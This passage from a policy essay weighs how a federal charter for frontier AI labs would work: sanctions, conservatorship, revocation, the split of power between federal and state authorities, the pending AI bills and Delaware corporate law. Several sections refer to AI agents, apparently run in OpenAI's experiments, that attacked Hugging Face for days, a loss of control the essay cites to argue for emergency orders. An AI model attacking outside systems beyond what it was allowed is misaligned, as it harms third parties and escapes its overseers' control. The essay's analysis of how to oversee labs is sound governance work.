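| Fine | The authority or a state attorney general | A breach, plus knowledge or recklessness for the largest fines | A court decides before the lab pays |
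| Removal of an officer or director | The authority | That person's dishonesty or repeated disregard of a safety duty | Hearing first, then appeal |
| Limit on activity | The authority | A serious or repeated breach related to the activity | Appeal while the limit stays in force |
| Conservatorship | The authority, by a supermajority vote | The lab cannot or will not control a grave danger, or is about to fail | The lab can quickly ask a judge to end it |
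| Revocation | The authority, by suing in federal court | Directors knowingly broke a major safety term, and milder sanctions failed or would fail | A court decides before the charter ends |

A corrective order tells a company to stop a practice or repair the damage. Under the U.S. Code, a bank normally gets a hearing 30 to 60 days after its regulator brings charges, and a contested order takes effect 30 days after the bank receives it. That is far too slow to stop AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days. The authority would also need emergency orders like those the U.S. Code gives the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These take effect as soon as the company receives them, unless a court intervenes.

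An emergency order should also state how the lab can resume work. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI laws and other governance instruments and found binding requirements for stopping a system in only seven. None fully specified what the operator must preserve or when it could restart. When the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company restored access in stages after training a filter to block the weakness that officials had cited, a condition that no statute had set.

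Legal power to stop an AI system works only if the lab can find every running copy. Perez had two language models classify about 1,200 incidents of AI harm. In cases involving AI agents where somebody could have stopped the system but did not, they mostly lacked technical capacity rather than legal authority. A charter should therefore require labs to rehearse shutdowns while examiners watch.

Fines need to be much larger than those in banking law. The U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter* caps the daily fine for a national bank at the lesser of $1 million or 1% of its assets, before inflation adjustments. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so $1 million would be about eight minutes' revenue. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models, or about $2 billion for Anthropic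 at that rate.

The authority should probably sue for fines in federal court instead of imposing them itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties, and a lab would claim the same right.

Bank regulators can also remove an officer and ban that person from the industry. A similar ban would be a serious threat in AI, where there are few frontier labs to work for. But removing Mark Zuckerberg as Meta's chief executive would achieve little if his shareholder votes let him install a loyal successor. The removal order should also suspend his votes on his successor and on safety.

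Limits on activity may be the most useful sanction, because they hurt a lab's prospects without cutting off its customers. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets, after its staff opened millions of accounts that customers did not request. The bank stayed open, but the cap lasted until June 2025. The authority could similarly bar a lab from training a larger model until it fixed its security, a restriction that would begin to hurt a frontier lab within months.

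### What the 2008 conservatorships achieved

In a conservatorship, a government agency takes over the powers of a company's directors and shareholders while the company keeps operating. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did this in September 2008. It replaced both chief executives, and the Treasury promised the companies money in return for preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of each company's ordinary shares. The companies kept buying mortgages, so the sudden change of control did not shut down the housing market.

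Both boards consented under heavy pressure, so no court had to decide whether the takeover was justified. The law also stops judges from interfering with most of a conservator's later actions. In 2012 the government changed its deal with the companies to take nearly all their profits. Shareholders sued, but in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the conservator could put the public's interests ahead of theirs.

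A conservator could keep a lab's services and security running after its managers had lost control of its AI agents. But the president can fire the heads of most regulators, so letting a regulator appoint a conservator could also give a president control of a frontier model. An ambitious president might use a minor breach of the charter as an excuse to take over a lab.

The law should therefore forbid the conservator from training new models or sharing the weights with other agencies. It should end the conservatorship after six months unless a judge extends it, because the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have lasted 18 years. A time limit would also make courts less likely to treat the lab as part of the government. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that Fannie Mae had not become a government body, partly because its conservatorship was temporary in principle.

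### Why states rarely revoke charters

States have long been able to end a company's existence through quo warranto (Latin for "by what authority"), an action in which a state asks a court to revoke the charter of a company that has abused it. *Quo Warranto in the Aftermath of Loper Bright* (Hall, 2026) describes how Ohio used this action in 1900 against a dairy company that coloured margarine to look like butter and refused to admit state inspectors. The company argued that criminal penalties were enough. Ohio's Supreme Court replied that a small fine would not deter a large business, and revoked the charter.

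By 1995, 49 states had laws that allowed charter revocation, but Hall writes that states have almost universally abandoned it as a deterrent to corporate wrongdoing. In Oregon he found only one case against a company for wrongdoing, which was the unlawful practice of optometry. The court stopped the practice but let the company survive. Ohio's court had done much the same in a similar case in 1936.

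A recent attempt to close a large organisation also failed. New York's attorney general sued in 2020 to dissolve the National Rifle Association over the misuse of its money. A judge ruled in 2022 that dissolution was too drastic, though the state later won a verdict against the association and its former leader, Wayne LaPierre. Judges prefer to stop misconduct without destroying the organisation when they can.

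Mandatory revocation would not solve this problem. The office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal says that charter violations would have "serious, mandatory consequences", though it does not say that every breach would end a charter. According to Hall, the Ohio Supreme Court held in 1988 that a judge could not refuse revocation once the state had proved certain grounds. If a chartering law worked that way, officials would have a strong reason not to prove a breach by a lab they wanted to keep open.

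Revocation is also open to political abuse. Hall recounts how Charles II of England used quo warranto to force new charters on towns and cities, and a court let him seize the City of London's privileges in 1683. Requiring the government to go to court protects a lab only if the judges are independent and the grounds for revocation are narrow.

National banks have this protection. Under the U.S. Code, the Comptroller must sue and prove that the directors knowingly broke the law or let others break it. After a bank is convicted of money laundering, the Comptroller instead holds a hearing and considers what the senior managers knew, whether the bank cooperated and improved its controls, and whether the local community would lose needed services. An AI law could use similar tests, but it should also let the authority stop dangerous work while the case continues.

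### Whether labs would believe the threat

The money-laundering rule lets regulators close a criminal bank, but a large bank has little reason to fear it. In 2024 TD Bank became the first American national bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering. The bank and its parent companies agreed to pay about $3 billion, and the OCC capped the bank's growth, but it kept its charter.

Closing OpenAI or Anthropic would be at least as hard. Businesses and government agencies have built these companies' models into their work, and rival labs might not have enough spare chips to take on all the customers at once. Closing a listed lab would also hurt pension funds that hold its shares but have no influence over its safety. Officials would expect to be blamed for the disruption and the losses, and the lab's lawyers would emphasize that risk to them.

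Large firms do sometimes close, however. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a conviction for obstructing justice, and its clients moved to other auditors. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the jobs of the firm's roughly 28,000 American employees. The case suggests that customers can adapt when competitors offer a similar service, but also that a legal mistake can do irreversible damage.

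Revocation is therefore a believable threat against a small lab but much less so against a large one. This would give large labs an unfair advantage, because they could take risks for which a smaller competitor would lose its charter. Limits on training would reduce the advantage. The authority could impose them on a large lab without disrupting its customers, so officials would be much more willing to use them than to revoke the lab's charter. A 50% chance of a training ban that costs shareholders $30 billion has the same expected cost as a 1% chance of losing a $1.5 trillion company.

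Congress could make the threat of closure more believable by requiring each lab to keep a plan for shutting down, as large banks must. The plan would identify customers, such as hospitals, that could not safely lose the service overnight, and arrange for another lab to serve them. Examiners should test these arrangements, because a lab has little reason to make its own closure easy.

### What happens after revocation

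A lab that held only a federal permission would still exist after revocation, but someone would have to wind up a lab that the federal charter had created. That process can be gradual. Hall describes a company in Puerto Rico that held 12,188 acres when the law allowed 500. A court revoked its charter but appointed a receiver, an independent manager, to keep the business running until a final settlement. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1942.

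The model weights would be the hardest asset to handle. A receiver normally tries to get the best price for creditors, and the highest bidder for the weights might be a careless competitor or a foreign government. The law should bar any sale of the weights to a buyer the authority has not approved, and let the authority block the sale of a model that no company can safely operate.

Deleting the weights would reduce the danger, but nobody could be certain that every copy was gone. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Cloud companies that serve the model may also hold copies. The authority could check that known copies had been deleted, which is one reason to make labs record every copy before anything goes wrong.

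Customers would need time to leave. When a bank loses its deposit insurance, the U.S. Code keeps its existing deposits insured for six months to two years. A receiver could likewise keep a lab's safer models running for six months while shutting down the dangerous one immediately.

The lab would probably go bankrupt, since a company with computing commitments as large as Anthropic's could not meet them without revenue from frontier AI. In bankruptcy, it could abandon many of its contracts, leaving suppliers to claim compensation alongside other creditors. The government could ordinarily still enforce safety rules. But the suppliers would look for new customers, most likely other frontier labs, so closing one lab could speed up its rivals.

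Many staff would move to those rivals too. That would preserve useful knowledge, but it could also spread the practices that caused the revocation, so the authority should consider separate bans on the managers responsible. Security staff would have to stay until the weights were safe. Each lab should set aside money to pay them, because creditors might otherwise claim it.

Shareholders would be paid last and might get nothing. They would have a weak claim to compensation from the government if the lab had knowingly broken terms it had accepted. Most would have had no say in the breach, though, and would probably lobby hard for a milder penalty.

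### Three ways to divide power with the states

A state attorney general is less likely to give in to a lab's lobbying if the lab employs few people in the state. Congress has to decide how much power to leave to state officials. Federal law can displace state law, set a minimum that states can exceed, or create one rule that federal and state officials both enforce.

Suppose the federal charter gives labs five days to report a serious incident. If federal law displaces state law, New York's 72-hour deadline no longer applies and only the federal authority can punish a late report. If federal law sets a minimum, New York keeps its deadline. If both governments enforce the federal rule, labs have five days everywhere, but New York's attorney general can sue a lab that misses the deadline.

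Frazier's preference for a single authority over numerous attorneys general comes closest to displacement. Jayapal combines the other two models. Her plan lets states both exceed the federal terms and enforce them, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### The lesson of national banks

Banking law has moved between these models. In 1864 Congress gave the Comptroller almost exclusive visitorial power (the power to inspect and supervise) over national banks. States chartered competing banks, so they had reason to harass the national ones.

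By the early 2000s, several states had passed laws against abusive mortgages, such as those with excessive fees. In January 2004 the OCC declared that national banks did not have to follow many of these laws. It also claimed that states could not enforce the laws that still applied to them. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both moved their main American banks from state to national charters that year.

Linda Watters, Michigan's financial regulator, wanted to keep supervising Wachovia Mortgage, a state-chartered subsidiary of a national bank. Michigan law let her investigate complaints that federal regulators had not adequately pursued. In *Watters v. Wachovia* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against her 5–3, holding that the subsidiary was subject to the OCC's supervision and not to Michigan's licensing, reporting and inspection rules.

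The Court set a limit two years later in *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009). New York's attorney general had asked several national banks for lending records because federal data suggested that they charged black and Hispanic borrowers more. The Court held, five to four, that inspecting a bank is different from enforcing the law against it. A state could sue a national bank under a state law that still applied, but could not demand the bank's records on its own authority.

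Critics argue that the OCC's policy removed state protection without replacing it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission agreed that the policy left borrowers without adequate protection. The economists Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar tested part of this argument in *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019). They found that after 2004, national banks in states with laws against abusive lending made more loans with penalties for early repayment, compared with national banks in other states. Some of their competitors also began offering riskier loans.

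But federal preemption cannot explain most of the abusive lending. The OCC said that in 2006 national banks and their subsidiaries made only about a tenth of subprime loans, which went to borrowers with weak credit. States supervised many of the worst lenders, and their enforcement helped but often came late. Ameriquest, one of those lenders, had made bad loans for years before it paid $325 million in 2006 to settle with 49 states.

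In 2010 Congress returned some power to the states. It reversed *Watters* for banks' subsidiaries and wrote the main rule from *Cuomo* into law. Federal law now generally displaces a state consumer finance law only if that law discriminates against national banks or significantly interferes with their powers. Congress also let state attorneys general enforce the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rules against national banks. Courts still have to decide which state laws interfere significantly, so this compromise gives banks less certainty than the OCC's policy did.

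### When uniform enforcement is weaker

A single authority can treat every lab the same whether it enforces its rules properly or hardly at all. Banks got more uniform treatment after 2004, but some borrowers lost protection. Conversely, fifty attorneys general could catch more breaches but interpret the same rule in conflicting ways.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that the federal government has far more capacity for complex regulation than any state. He is probably right about its potential, but Congress must also pay for the staff. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen warns in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that a law without federal workers to enforce it is "just words on paper". Enforcement would also depend on the president's priorities. In December 2025, the White House ordered the Justice Department to challenge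 state AI laws it considered inconsistent with federal policy, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

One set of rules with several enforcers would be better. The authority alone would inspect labs and interpret the charter's technical terms, while state attorneys general could sue over breaches. The attorneys general would need the authority's inspection findings, under strict confidentiality, because without them they would often lack the evidence to sue. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government article by the sponsors of a June 2026 draft bill, proposes a voluntary version in which attorneys general could opt in to receive labs' reports and take enforcement action.

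The charter law must also prevent a weak federal case from blocking a strong state one. Under the federal law on children's online privacy, a state cannot sue a company over a violation while a federal case about it is pending. With a similar rule, a federal authority that wanted to protect a lab could block a state's suit by filing a modest case and letting it drag on. The charter law could instead let the state's case continue and require courts to subtract any federal fine from the state's.

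### California, New York and Illinois under each model

The choice of model would affect three state laws most directly.

| State law | Federal law displaces it | Federal law sets a minimum | Both enforce one federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state loses its safety plans and confidential reports on internal models | The state keeps both and can add duties | California can sue over the charter's safety terms but not its own |
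| New York's RAISE Act | The 72-hour deadline and the state's power to write detailed rules disappear | The state keeps both | New York enforces the federal deadline, even if it is longer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The annual audits due from 2028 never begin | Labs face state audits as well as federal examiners | Illinois can sue over faults that federal examiners find |

Displacing state law would be easiest to justify where the charter replaced each state duty with a stronger one. Bullock identifies weaknesses in the state laws that a charter could fix. He writes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a safety plan that describes its practices only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to require more. Under SB 315, labs choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete for business by being lenient. Bullock calls replacing the states' rules on audits, transparency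 and incidents with strong federal versions a reasonable compromise, but he opposes displacing other state laws on AI development.

It is not always clear whether the federal or state version of a rule is stronger. The June draft would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls this a vast expansion, because it reads the state laws as capping total liability for an incident at $1 million to $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the federal penalties might be weaker, since the state laws do not clearly stop officials from punishing several violations on the same day. A drafter should settle such questions before giving up any state penalty.

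A federal minimum would preserve the state laws but could leave labs with several deadlines and audits. This burden may be modest for now. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* says the three state laws are moving the country towards a common baseline. If other states passed very different laws, the argument for one federal rule would be stronger.

A charter could also weaken state laws by accident. If Congress copied the banks' visitorial rule, a lab could argue that Illinois's audits and California's confidential reports were inspections reserved for the authority, even if Congress had promised not to displace state safety laws. Jayapal models her charter on banking and also promises to preserve state law, so her bill should state that the authority's power to inspect does not cancel state audit and reporting duties.

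A clause that displaced all state rules on a lab's governance could do similar damage. It might end California's agreement with OpenAI and the conditions on the company that the Delaware Department of Justice announced in October 2025. Congress could avoid this by preserving charity law and existing agreements with states. It should also preserve general laws on nuisance and unfair competition, which California used to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

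## Reaching the same aims without a federal charter

Congress could let federal examiners inspect a lab, and let states sue it, without changing the lab's Delaware charter. A drafter therefore has to ask which aims require a federal charter. The main aims are uniform rules, public monitoring, protection of a lab's mission and the power to stop dangerous conduct. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, all of which focus on monitoring labs and stopping dangerous models.

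### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act mainly regulates how companies manage risk. Large developers would write and follow a safety plan that covers how they test models, protect the weights, and decide whether to release models or use them internally. An outside auditor would check each year that they follow the plan. The largest developers would also hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough.

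Under the bill, a plan is good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). This test is loose, because a lab that expects its model to cure cancer could use that hope to justify a substantial chance of disaster.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could cause more than $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The lab could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A lab that ignored an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and a wilful violation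 would also be a crime. For comparison, $10 million is about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The Hugging Face attack would have been a reportable loss of control under this bill. It is less clear whether the Secretary could have suspended OpenAI's experiments. Officials could have argued that agents able to break into one company might do $1 billion of damage elsewhere, and OpenAI could have disputed that.

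Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's November revision would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July version gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

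Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a license for each advanced model before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verifiers.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the labs to test models before both internal use and release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face could presumably have claimed damages from OpenAI. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, could limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which would allow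 it to ban fully automated AI research.

Don Beyer, one of the three sponsors, was still asking experts for comments when they released their outline on November 19, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

None of these bills is known to regulate who owns a lab. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to regulating corporate structure. Its July text in the U.S. House of Representatives requires "internal governance practices" that ensure a company carries out its safety plan. A verifier could criticise a board that never sees test results, but could not reject a founder's voting control.

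### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic's draft bill would require tests, published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to Baker Botts. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that labs could pay these evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result.

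The draft is more cautious than the FRONTIER Act about emergencies. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for a president to punish a lab he disliked, but a hearing takes time, and AI agents can do a lot of damage in a day. Anthropic has a direct interest in this clause because the government forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

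OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI review frontier models, with help from private assessors, and would leave developers liable for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that this review will be effective only if CAISI has enough staff to keep up with every release. It also notes that the blueprint states liability as a single principle that somebody still has to turn into a workable standard.

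| Proposal | What it mainly regulates | Who checks, and who can stop a model | Terms on corporate structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The company's management of risk | Private auditors and verifiers check; the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model | Internal governance of safety, but not ownership |
| MONITOR Act | The release | Private verifiers check; a federal regulator must approve | None reported |
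| SAFE AI Act draft | The model, and how the company develops it | Government evaluators check; the Commerce Secretary can block a model | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft | The company's safety practices, and the model in an emergency | Registered evaluators check; a judge can halt a model | None reported |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The model and its release | CAISI and private assessors check | None reported |

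### Uniform rules and public monitoring

Congress could make safety rules uniform by displacing state laws, but it is moving away from this. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision would let states keep laws that are more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. The answer could be unclear if a state demanded faster reports than the federal law but from fewer companies.

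In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to King, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states later signed a letter against the preemption clause in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. A charter law would face the same opposition if it displaced state rules. States could get some uniformity without Congress by adopting a common text, as they did for commercial contracts with the Uniform Commercial Code, though any state could still amend its version.

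Public monitoring does not need a charter either. The SAFE AI draft would place federal evaluators inside the labs through an ordinary statute. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with about five frontier labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. The executive branch is also acting without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

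Congress could also require unlisted labs such as OpenAI to file the reports on ownership, directors and executive pay that listed companies already file.

### Stopping dangerous conduct

All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, and narrower bills would help it do so in practice. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them or cut off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A chartering authority would need the same tools, and a charter would not make them work better.

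An emergency order stops one model without closing the lab, but the president can fire the Commerce Secretary at will, so these powers are as exposed to political favouritism as a charter would be. A charter law could copy one protection from the July FRONTIER Act, which makes the Secretary's orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not cite that risk to restrict a model under another law with weaker safeguards.

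### Simmons's case for Delaware

The bills leave a lab's mission to its board and to state corporate law, usually Delaware's. Simmons thinks Delaware does this job adequately. He compares the state to a federal agency because its legislature and courts make rules that most large American companies follow, and Congress can override those rules. Delaware's Court of Chancery also has specialist judges who decide corporate disputes without juries, and their decisions give companies detailed guidance.

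Simmons fears that federal charters would bring politics into companies' internal structure and turn cooperation between federal and state authorities into hostility. He also warns that capital could move elsewhere. In 2021 he predicted that Congress would instead intrude piecemeal on Delaware law and regulate companies' treatment of outsiders more strictly. The AI bills of 2026 fit the second prediction well.

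A federal safety agency can send inspectors, set technical standards and act for people who have no connection with the company, whereas Delaware's courts wait for someone to sue, usually a shareholder. The courts can decide whether directors were disloyal, but they have no staff to check whether a lab's test environment is secure. Delaware could therefore regulate disputes between Anthropic's directors and shareholders well and still do little to protect everybody else.

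### When Simmons would accept a federal charter

Simmons's exception for a proven state benefit-corporation law does not fit AI labs yet. A useful test of the public benefit corporation (PBC) would be a court making a lab's directors reverse a decision to put profit over safety, but no lab has faced such a case. His exception for companies that take a charter to escape severe penalties might interest OpenAI, though it might reasonably prefer to pay a fine, since the charter's terms would not bind its competitors.

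The exception for bailouts and other major government support could apply suddenly. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI chips, then withdrew the remark after criticism. If a lab with spending commitments as large as Anthropic's ran short of money and asked for a rescue, Congress would have the bargaining power to demand a charter in return. But it would be designing that charter in a financial panic, which is a good reason to draft the terms beforehand.

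### Whether states compete to please managers

Delaware can be a good national regulator only if competition for incorporations encourages good law. William Cary, a former SEC chairman, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that it does the opposite. Managers largely decide where a company incorporates, so states that want the fees write laws that suit managers. He called this a race for the bottom and accused Delaware's courts of favouring managers too.

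Ralph Winter, a Yale professor, replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that if Delaware let managers cheat shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it more expensive to raise money, and a buyer could profit by taking one over and moving it to a state with better laws. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore choose laws that investors liked. Roberta Romano, whom Simmons cites, added that the federal government has nothing comparable to lose if it treats companies badly.

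The evidence is mixed. Robert Daines found in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, which supports Winter's view. Guhan Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) found that the advantage was limited to smaller companies and disappeared after the mid-1990s.

Both sides of this debate focus on harm to shareholders, but AI safety is mainly concerned with harm to people outside the company. Winter's mechanism works because investors lose money when managers cheat them. If a lab's model kills people who own no shares, the share price falls only by what the company expects to pay. Investors might even prefer a state that lets a lab move faster. Lucian Bebchuk's *Federalism and the Corporation* (1992) argues that competition between states works badly for rules that protect people outside the company.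 A drafter can therefore accept Winter's argument about shareholders and still want federal rules on a lab's duties to the public.

### Departures to Texas and Nevada

Cary's supporters can cite recent changes in Delaware law. In 2024 a Delaware judge struck down a contract that let the founder of the investment bank Moelis veto many board decisions. Delaware's legislature promptly authorised such contracts. A lab could use one to give a safety trust a veto over risky releases, or to give its founder a veto over the safety committee.

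In March 2025 Delaware relaxed its rules on deals with controlling shareholders. To avoid close review by a court, these deals had generally needed approval from both independent directors and the other shareholders. Now either approval is usually enough, unless the controlling shareholder is buying out the others. The same law narrowed the records that shareholders can demand, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes. A shareholder who suspects that a board ignored warnings about a model may therefore be unable to get the emails that would prove it.

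Texas and Nevada give managers even more protection. A Texas law of May 2025 lets listed companies stop shareholders with less than 3% of the shares from suing directors on the company's behalf, and Tesla adopted that limit within days. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion. Nevada generally protects directors from liability unless they commit fraud, engage in intentional misconduct or knowingly break the law. Dropbox and Roblox reincorporated there in 2025, and Coinbase chose Texas later that year.

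Winter's supporters can answer that most large companies have stayed in Delaware and that Tesla's outside shareholders voted for the move to Texas. They might also say that Delaware had become too strict, and cite its own Supreme Court's decision in December 2025 to restore Elon Musk's pay package. But for a frontier lab the trend is discouraging, because only shareholders can enforce a PBC's balancing duty, and all three states have made it harder for them to sue.

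### Federal minimum standards for boards

Cary proposed that Congress set minimum standards for larger companies and leave chartering to the states, since he considered federal charters politically unrealistic. Under his standards, directors would owe federal duties of loyalty and fairness, and companies could no longer issue nonvoting shares.

Congress could do the same for labs, with standards aimed at safety. Any company that trained frontier models would need a majority of independent directors, a board committee entitled to see all safety tests, and a safety officer whom the chief executive could not dismiss. Shareholders could not remove a director for delaying a model. Because the rules would apply to any company that trained these models, a lab could not avoid them by reincorporating in Nevada or staying private.

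This would provide much of what a charter offers, with less risk of capture and delay. Labs would not have to wait for permission, and officials could not withhold it to punish a critic. But a founder could meet every standard by appointing loyal friends who count as independent on paper. An official with power to reject the board might catch that, but could also reject directors for political reasons.

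### Stronger enforcement for public benefit corporations

Delaware could strengthen the PBC form by letting its attorney general enforce the balancing duty and by requiring each PBC to publish an annual report on its public benefit. Currently, a PBC has to give its shareholders a statement on this only every two years, and it doesn't have to make the statement public.

PBC status is also easy to give up. Delaware once required a two-thirds vote to drop it, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the company's charter requires more. A higher threshold for frontier labs would protect their missions from a temporary majority of impatient investors. But a lab that disliked the higher threshold could reincorporate elsewhere before it took effect, so Congress would have to set it for every state.

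### Restructuring companies after a conviction

Governments sometimes change how a company is run after it breaks the law. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire its equipment started. It was bankrupt and needed the state's approval for its recovery plan. California's utility regulator demanded a chief safety officer, a chief risk officer and a six-step process of increasing supervision that could end with PG&E losing its licence. The company also replaced most of its board.

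Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to federal crimes the same year. In November 2025 a judge approved a settlement negotiated with the states. It ends the Sackler family's ownership and turns the business into a new company with a public-health mission.

So public officials can rewrite a company's purpose, board and ownership without a chartering law. But both companies were bankrupt, which gave the officials unusual leverage. A rich lab could fight such an order for years, and a California lab does not need a utility licence. The larger problem is that PG&E's reforms came only after 84 deaths, and a worse accident with a frontier model might leave nobody able to reform the lab.

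### What only a charter adds

Under minimum standards, a lab can adopt any structure that meets the rules, and officials react if it breaks them. Under a charter, the lab needs approval for its structure before it starts work and again before any major change. For example, OpenAI planned in December 2024 to end its nonprofit's control. A new board that met federal standards could have gone ahead, but a chartering authority could have refused the plan for weakening the mission, even if OpenAI had never been a charity.

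The government occasionally gets this kind of control through a single deal. In June 2025 it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel in return for a "golden share", which allows the president to appoint a director and veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. The government could demand this because a foreign buyer needed its clearance. A charter law, or a licence with the same terms, would apply to every frontier lab and remain in force after any particular deal had closed.

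| Aim | Instrument other than a charter | Position in December 2026 | What it would leave undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rules | A federal safety law that displaces state laws | All three main bills keep stronger state laws | States can add duties unless Congress displaces them |
| Public monitoring | Government evaluators, and public reports from unlisted labs | The SAFE AI draft provides the evaluators | Officials can see a bad ownership structure but not reject it |
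| Protection of a lab's mission | Federal board standards and stronger PBC enforcement | The main bills are not known to include either | Founders can still appoint loyal directors |
| Power to stop dangerous conduct | Emergency orders, release licences and state lawsuits | All three bills would let officials block models; California is suing OpenAI | Officials must first learn of the danger |
| Prior approval and continuing control of the company's form | One-off deals, such as the U.S. Steel golden share | Only Rep. Jayapal's framework proposes it for AI companies in general | Labs that need nothing from the government can refuse a deal |
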